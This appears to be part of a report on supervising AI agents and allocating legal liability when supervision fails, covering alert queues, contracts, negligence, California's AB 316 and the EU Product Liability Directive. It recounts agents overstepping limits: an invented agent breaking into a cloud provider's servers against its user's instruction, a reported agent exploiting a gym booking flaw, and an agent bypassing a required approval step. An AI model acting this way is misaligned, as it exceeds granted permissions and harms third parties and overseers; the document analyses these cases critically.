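| Agents per supervisor | Time busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 1.5 minutes | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 16 | 80% | 24 minutes | 68% |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all |

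A supervisor with ten agents is idle half the time but still starts handling a third of the alerts late. A manager who looked only at how busy supervisors are would probably assign each of them more agents.

Sharing the queue greatly reduces delays with the same staff and workload. If five supervisors cover all fifty agents together, and each alert goes to whoever is free, fewer than 2% of alerts wait over five minutes. The software should assign each alert to one named person, so that nobody assumes a colleague has taken it. Filling five posts day and night requires 21 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, but the vendor in the pricing example had a dozen employees in total.

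The formula assumes that alerts are independent, but in a feedback loop they often aren't. If a bad update or a popular new trick affects all fifty retailers at once, fifty alerts arrive together. Five people need an hour to clear them, and the last retailers wait 54 minutes. At $10,000 an hour per retailer, the total loss would be about $275,000. Adding two or three people wouldn't reduce the loss much, but letting any one of the five pause every agent at once would. Pausing the agents for all fifty retailers for an hour costs about $25,000.

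### Why keep human supervisors at all?

For single, fast, repetitive approvals, a firm should mostly replace its supervisors with automatic checks. The classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, compared with 14% for people.

People are more useful in situations that no designer planned for. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York. The captain judged that the aircraft couldn't reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River, and everyone survived. He had also started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, which kept the electrical systems working. He had about three and a half minutes, reliable instruments, undisputed authority, years of training and only one aircraft to look after.

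The record is also biased against supervisors. Investigators write long reports about accidents like Three Mile Island, where operators switched off the pumps, but not about the thousands of times an operator notices an odd reading and prevents an accident. People also do badly in the planted-error tests, which avoid this bias, but those tests cover the kind of work that suits people least.

Even a weak human check may also catch common-mode errors, which are errors that two related models both miss. How often this happens is an open question, but a firm could measure it for its own system by planting errors and recording which ones only the people found.

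The last reason has less to do with accuracy. Someone who loses a loan or a job because of an automated decision may want a person who can listen, change the outcome and answer for it. Green would object that such a person often provides little more than the appearance of accountability. To give the role more substance, Htin suggests requiring judges to write down their view of a case before seeing an algorithm's risk score, and to reconcile the two if they differ. A bank could ask its credit officers to do the same with a random sample of applications each week. That would take them longer than clicking "approve", but the bank would learn where its officers and its model disagree.

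## Contracts, negligence and product liability when supervision fails

When nobody stops a harmful AI system in time, the firms that build and use it can divide much of the loss between themselves by contract. Injured outsiders usually have to sue for negligence or, if a defective product harmed them, under product liability law.

### What a contract can settle

A contract turns an allocation of duties into promises that the firms can enforce against each other. For the refund agent that one vendor supplies to fifty retailers, the main terms might look like this:

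| Term | Example | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of each duty | Vendor's engineer pauses the agent; retailer's duty manager is the backup | Each firm waits for the other |
| Response deadline | Ten minutes to acknowledge an alert | An alert goes unread overnight |
| Access to logs | Vendor keeps tool-call logs for two years and supplies them within a day | Neither firm can prove what went wrong |
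| Power to suspend | Either firm may pause refunds for 30 minutes in good faith without owing compensation | A manager hesitates for fear of a claim |
| Indemnity (a promise to reimburse a loss) | Vendor repays the retailer for losses that a missing limit caused | Retailer pays for the vendor's mistake |
| Cap on liability | $500,000 per retailer per year | One bad night bankrupts the vendor |

Agents also place orders and accept prices, and a court may hold their owners to a bad deal. IMDA discusses a 2020 Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. A customer's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the program, found that the programmer had not known of any mistake,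 and held the trades binding. The minority would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error.

Neither test works well for AI agents. The programmer may never have considered the choice the agent made, and a test of what seems reasonable afterwards leaves traders unsure which deals will stand. A firm can avoid such disputes by reserving a right to cancel. In IMDA's example, agents buy goods all week and staff review the purchases once a week, so the contract lets the company reverse any purchase within a week.

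### Outsiders, disclaimers and the squeezed middle

Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it, a rule lawyers call privity. If the pricing vendor promises its retailer a price cap and then omits it, a shopper who overpaid generally can't sue on that promise. A liability cap in the licence also can't reduce what the vendor owes to an injured person outside the contract.

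Even between the parties, contract terms often reflect bargaining power more than control over the risk. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harm in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way to allocate liability along the supply chain. The law firm warns that this may leave application developers in a "squeezed middle" if their customers won't accept a disclaimer and their model supplier insists on one.

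The refund vendor could easily owe far more than it can recover. Suppose it accepts liability of up to $500,000 to each retailer, while the model developer caps its liability to the vendor at $10,000. If a fault in the model costs each of 50 retailers $500,000, the vendor owes $25 million and recovers $10,000. A cap on the vendor's total liability for any one incident would help the vendor, but the retailers would then bear the losses above the cap.

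Consumers have the least power to negotiate. Some members of IMDA's working group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the end user with all the risk. Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act and its consumer protection law limit some disclaimers, but the group left open how far firms should be able to disclaim responsibility for what an agent does. A warning that an agent "may act unexpectedly" gives the user almost nothing to act on. A disclosure that the agent skipped a required confirmation once in every 200 test tasks, for example, would be more useful.

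### The agent that broke into a cloud provider

IMDA's paper uses an invented case to examine how negligence law would treat outsiders. Alice, a consumer, uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y. Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for those actions. Z, a cloud provider, stores a document with Alice's phone number and credit card details, and she gives the agent access to it. She tells the agent to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact action.

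Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that hour, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as a high-impact action that requires Alice's permission, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

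Something similar happened in Australia three months after the paper came out. *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user a spot* (Sharma, 2026) reports that a man asked an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Claude to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months earlier than the system was meant to allow, and removed another person from a waitlist. The stakes were tiny, but the user hadn't asked the agent to do these things.

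### Duty and breach

Z and the identity theft victims would first have to show that someone owed them a duty of care. The working group mostly agreed that each firm could foresee that its carelessness might harm people like them. Proximity, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties, is harder to show. Y had no dealings with Z's other customers, and a duty to protect them might amount to a duty to the whole world. In favor of a duty, Y intends large numbers of people to use its agent, and users expect Y to keep patching the software.

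The UK taskforce gives that second argument some support by suggesting that an application developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to reduce a risk. A&O Shearman thinks this gives developers little incentive to withhold fixes, because a developer that stops issuing them will cause more harm and may breach its duty anyway. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty if the harm came from an unforeseeable use. Some members of the Singapore group would expect more of model developers, because these developers have the most control over the model's behaviour.

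If a duty exists, the next step is to compare what each party did with what a reasonable party in its position would have done. The Hand formula is one way to judge what is reasonable.

| Party | What reasonable care might include | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts; disclose how often it fails to | How much testing is enough for a model with countless uses |
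| Tool provider | Supply a browser tool that works; block sites known to be harmful | The tool correctly carried out the agent's commands |
| Company Y | Test the whole agent; build in human approval | Whether a general warning is enough |
| Alice | Set sensible instructions; watch the agent | Whether a "reasonable non-technical user" has to stay awake |
| Z | Take standard security measures | Whether it should also guard against agents specifically |

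Alice has a good defence because she gave a clear instruction, and having to watch an assistant constantly would defeat much of the purpose of using one. Z took industry-standard precautions, so a court would have little reason to reduce its compensation on the ground of contributory negligence (a claimant's own carelessness).

The working group thought it possible that everyone had taken reasonable care and the break-in happened anyway. That may be too generous to Y. Alice's instruction was only text in a prompt, and IMDA's description of the case mentions nothing outside the model that enforced it. Y could have restricted the agent to ordinary use of websites, or had separate software hold risky actions until Alice approved them on her phone. Alice might then have missed a place in the class, but that would have been a minor loss.

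### Proving the cause

The claimants also have to prove that the breach caused their loss, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened "but for" the breach. The agent's behaviour came from its training, Y's design and Alice's instructions, and the firms they are suing hold the evidence about the first two. The working group disagreed about how serious this difficulty is. Some members saw an ordinary problem of proof that courts could handle case by case, while others thought AI made the problem exceptional.

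The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it indicates that the agent knew about her instruction and disregarded it. The agent would probably have disregarded a more careful prompt too. But the written reasoning may be wrong, so a court should also look for other evidence.

One option that the UK taskforce mentions is to run simulations with different inputs or guardrails. Suppose an expert reruns the midnight booking 200 times for each version of the agent, and writes r₀ for the rate of break-ins in the original version and r₁ for the rate with a precaution added. If the precaution never causes a break-in that would not otherwise have happened, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

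1 − r₁ / r₀

| Version | Break-ins in 200 runs | Chance that the change would have prevented the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | |
| Stricter prompt from Alice | 24 | 20% |
| Y's software blocks risky actions until Alice approves | 0 | Close to 100% |

Civil courts generally decide whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. By that standard, on these invented figures, Y's omission caused the loss and Alice's wording did not. The test is only as reliable as the reconstruction, which requires the exact version of the model, the instructions and the state of Z's website that night.

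If a firm has failed to keep records, an English court may draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final UK statement also discusses "material contribution" as a way to prove causation where several causes combined. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* adds that courts have so far applied this principle mostly to industrial disease and clinical negligence, so it is uncertain how far it would help a claimant against several AI firms.

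Some cases don't need an expert. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer fault from that fact without examining the software.

### Is unpredictable behaviour foreseeable?

Finally, the loss must not be too remote, which means that its type must have been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach. Some members of the working group considered the break-in an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from a request to book a class. Others replied that everybody knows agents act in unexpected ways, so a firm that gives one more autonomy has foreseen and accepted the risk.

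Courts can partly avoid this problem by asking whether a firm could foresee the type of harm and generally ignoring how it came about. In IMDA's example, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial loss. On that approach, Y would be liable if a court defined the type of harm as "financial loss to others", but might not be if the court defined it as "losses from breaking into a third party's servers".

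Taken alone, the second group's argument would make careless firms liable for consequences of any kind. If knowing that agents are unpredictable makes every harm foreseeable, remoteness no longer limits liability. It is better to ask what developers and deployers knew about the particular type of harm at the time of the breach.

That knowledge is growing quickly. One member described a real agent that had fixed a bug but needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. After that case, the Australian gym and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a provider could hardly call it unforeseeable that an agent might bypass a barrier to finish its task. The dispute will still matter for new kinds of harm. If a court finds such harm too remote, the victim bears the loss unless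 legislators decide otherwise.

### California rules out one defence

California has dealt with part of this problem by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Legislators were mostly acting as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant that had won with this argument. The best-known attempt was by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline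 to pay $812.02.

Business groups feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. The Senate responded in September 2025 with an amendment that preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Plaintiffs must still prove all the elements of their case.

Under California's AB 316, Company Y could not defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on the break-in alone. But it could still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the break-in, which in practice is nearly the same argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had itself warned in *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that autonomous systems can behave in ways developers and deployers can't foresee. AB 316 makes people and companies answerable for their AI systems but leaves courts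 to decide when they were at fault. It also doesn't help divide liability when agents from three companies cause harm together, as in Srinivasan's example.

### The EU treats software as a product

The European Union has gone much further for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

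Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A model developer may also be liable if its model is a defective component. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside any commercial activity.

Several rules suit systems that change after sale. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software they control, including software they can still update, or if the product lacked an update it needed to stay safe. An older AI system counts as newly released on the date that an update or its own learning substantially modifies it in the legal sense.

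Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, along with the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This largely settles the Singapore group's dispute for harm that the Directive covers, although a manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. National governments may remove this defence for specific categories of product.

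Once claimants have made a plausible case, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

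Contract terms can't reduce what a manufacturer owes to an injured person under the Directive, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Company Y's disclaimer would not defeat an injured person's claim under the Directive.

### What the Directive leaves to national law

But no one in the Singapore case could make such a claim, because the Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how the Directive would treat several losses if the products involved were defective and came onto the EU market after the start date.

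| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient injured because a hospital's risk model fails | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photos that an agent permanently deletes | Yes | Private data |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | Business data |
| Borrower whom a faulty credit model overcharges | No | Purely financial loss |
| Cloud provider Z's lost income | No | Z is a company |
| Identity theft after the leak at Z | No | A leak doesn't destroy data, and the loss is purely financial |

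Many feedback loops in pricing, lending and refunds cause only financial losses, so the new rules will do little about them. Victims have to rely on contract, data protection law or national rules on fault.

Most claims against deployers also remain under national law. The Directive covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and similar suppliers, so it does not cover a hospital that only uses a product. A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it builds its own system, or if it substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. Article 25 of the AI Act similarly treats a deployer that makes such a modification as a provider.

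Suppose a risk model fails to raise an alarm because of a defect, and a hospital nurse ignores a clear warning on another screen. The patient can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, because a third party's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. If the patient sues the hospital instead, the Directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply. The patient may therefore find it easier to win against the manufacturer, even if the nurse was more to blame.

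According to the taskforce, a hospital trust can be liable under English law for harm from a faulty diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps, because it can't delegate its duty to keep patients safe. The trust then has to seek a contribution from the tool's developer. British product liability law generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, although the Law Commission is reviewing how it treats pure software.

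### Strict liability or negligence?

The Directive and the hospital's duty both impose strict liability, and IMDA's working group was divided over whether to extend it to AI agents in general. The best argument for extending it is that victims wouldn't have to reconstruct how an opaque system was designed and trained before anyone paid them. The firms could argue afterwards about how much each owes.

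Strict liability also changes vendors' incentives. Suppose a vendor has taken every reasonable precaution, and its agent still causes $300,000 of harm to outsiders each year. Under negligence law the vendor pays nothing, so the harm doesn't affect its decisions. Under strict liability it would have to raise its prices, find a better safeguard or sell the agent for fewer purposes.

The main objection to strict liability is that a firm's exposure may be open-ended. Strict liability traditionally applies to dangerous activities and defective products, whose harm is usually easier to delimit. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay without proof of fault. Some members thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the escaping water, while others doubted that agents are "dangerous" in this sense. A fault in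 an agent can also affect thousands of strangers, and a small firm might stay out of the market because it can't insure against that risk.

The group also worried that users would have less reason to supervise an agent if somebody else always paid. But courts can reduce a careless user's compensation, and deployers can remain liable for their own faults. The paper also records a concern that strict liability would treat firms that invest in safeguards the same as firms that don't. This objection is weaker, because a firm whose safeguards work causes fewer accidents and so pays less.

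The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI on their own if they consider the technology socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

IMDA lists several positions in between. The last column applies them to Alice's agent.

| Position | How it works | Result in Alice's case |
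|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses only | Strict liability for uses such as medicine; negligence elsewhere | Probably no strict liability for a personal assistant |
| Cap on the amount | Y pays without proof of fault up to a fixed sum | Z and the other victims share that sum |
| Limit by distance | Y is strictly liable only to those one step from the agent | Z recovers; its customers must prove fault |
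| Consumer products only | Strict liability when a business supplies a consumer | Y is liable, since it supplied Alice |
| One firm pays first | Y compensates everyone, then recovers from other firms | Victims don't have to identify the faulty component |
| Presumption | A court presumes a fact unless the firm disproves it | Y might have to prove that it took care |

Outsiders can't tell which part of the system failed, so it suits them best to have one firm pay first. Y is the natural choice because it assembled the agent and has contracts with both its suppliers and its users. For agents that hire other agents, Srinivasan suggests a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. Either rule needs compulsory insurance, because otherwise a victim's compensation will depend on whether the chosen firm can pay.

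### Dividing a $1 million loss

An invented example shows how much these rules can change the result. A farm uses a vendor's AI agent to pump water from a wet field into a ditch. One night the ditch overflows and water seeps back into the field, so the sensors show wetter soil and the agent pumps harder. The flood does $1 million of damage to a garden centre next door. A daily pumping limit, which the vendor had left out, would have prevented all of the damage. The farm's manager ignored an alert, and responding to it would have prevented $700,000 of the damage.

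Suppose a court finds both firms negligent. The manager could not have prevented the first $300,000 of damage, so the vendor is responsible for that part. Either firm could have prevented the other $700,000, so an equal split is a reasonable starting point. The vendor's share is then $300,000 + $350,000 = $650,000, or 65%, and the farm's is $350,000, or 35%. Courts don't have to follow this method, and a judge who thought the manager's conduct was especially bad could assign the farm a larger share. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the inattentive driver.

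What each firm finally pays also depends on the liability rule and any cap in the licence. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes the garden centre only its own share. Under joint liability, the garden centre can collect the full amount from either firm, which must then try to recover the other's share. A cap in the licence limits the vendor's liability to the farm, here to $100,000. The table assumes that the cap covers claims for a contribution and that a court would uphold it.

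| Situation | Vendor bears | Farm bears | Garden centre bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solvent, no cap | $650,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
| Proportionate liability, farm insolvent | $650,000 | $0 | $350,000 |
| Joint liability, farm insolvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Joint liability and cap; garden centre sues the farm | $100,000 | $900,000 | $0 |
| Joint liability and cap; garden centre sues the vendor | $650,000 | $350,000 | $0 |

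If the farm goes bankrupt, either the garden centre or the vendor has to bear the farm's $350,000 share of the loss. Joint liability puts it on the vendor, which is hard on a firm that has already paid for its own mistake. But the vendor chose the farm as a customer and could have required it to carry insurance, while the garden centre could do neither.

The cap never reduces the garden centre's compensation while the farm is solvent, but it makes each firm's share of the loss depend on which one the garden centre sues. A well-advised vendor would prevent this with an indemnity, under which the farm repays anything the vendor pays above $100,000. The farm would then bear $900,000 whichever firm was sued. If the farm were insolvent, the indemnity would be worthless and the vendor would again bear the full $1 million.

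Such a cap also weakens the vendor's reason to build the missing limit. Suppose the limit costs the vendor $2,000 a year per farm, and without it a flood like this has a 1% chance of happening each year. The limit is worth building because it prevents $10,000 of expected damage a year. It saves the vendor an expected $6,500 a year if the vendor would bear $650,000 per flood, but only $1,000 if the vendor would bear $100,000, in which case the vendor will leave it out.

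The firms can keep a liability cap for ordinary faults and exclude breaches of the supervision duties from it. The vendor would then bear its full share if it omitted a limit that the contract required, and the farm would bear its full share if it didn't answer an alert in time. Pinsent Masons reports that English law could treat the farm's own losses similarly, since a court may reduce a commercial user's damages if the user failed to intervene when errors first emerged. If the flood had also ruined $200,000 of the farm's crops and the court applied the same shares, the farm would recover $130,000 from the vendor.
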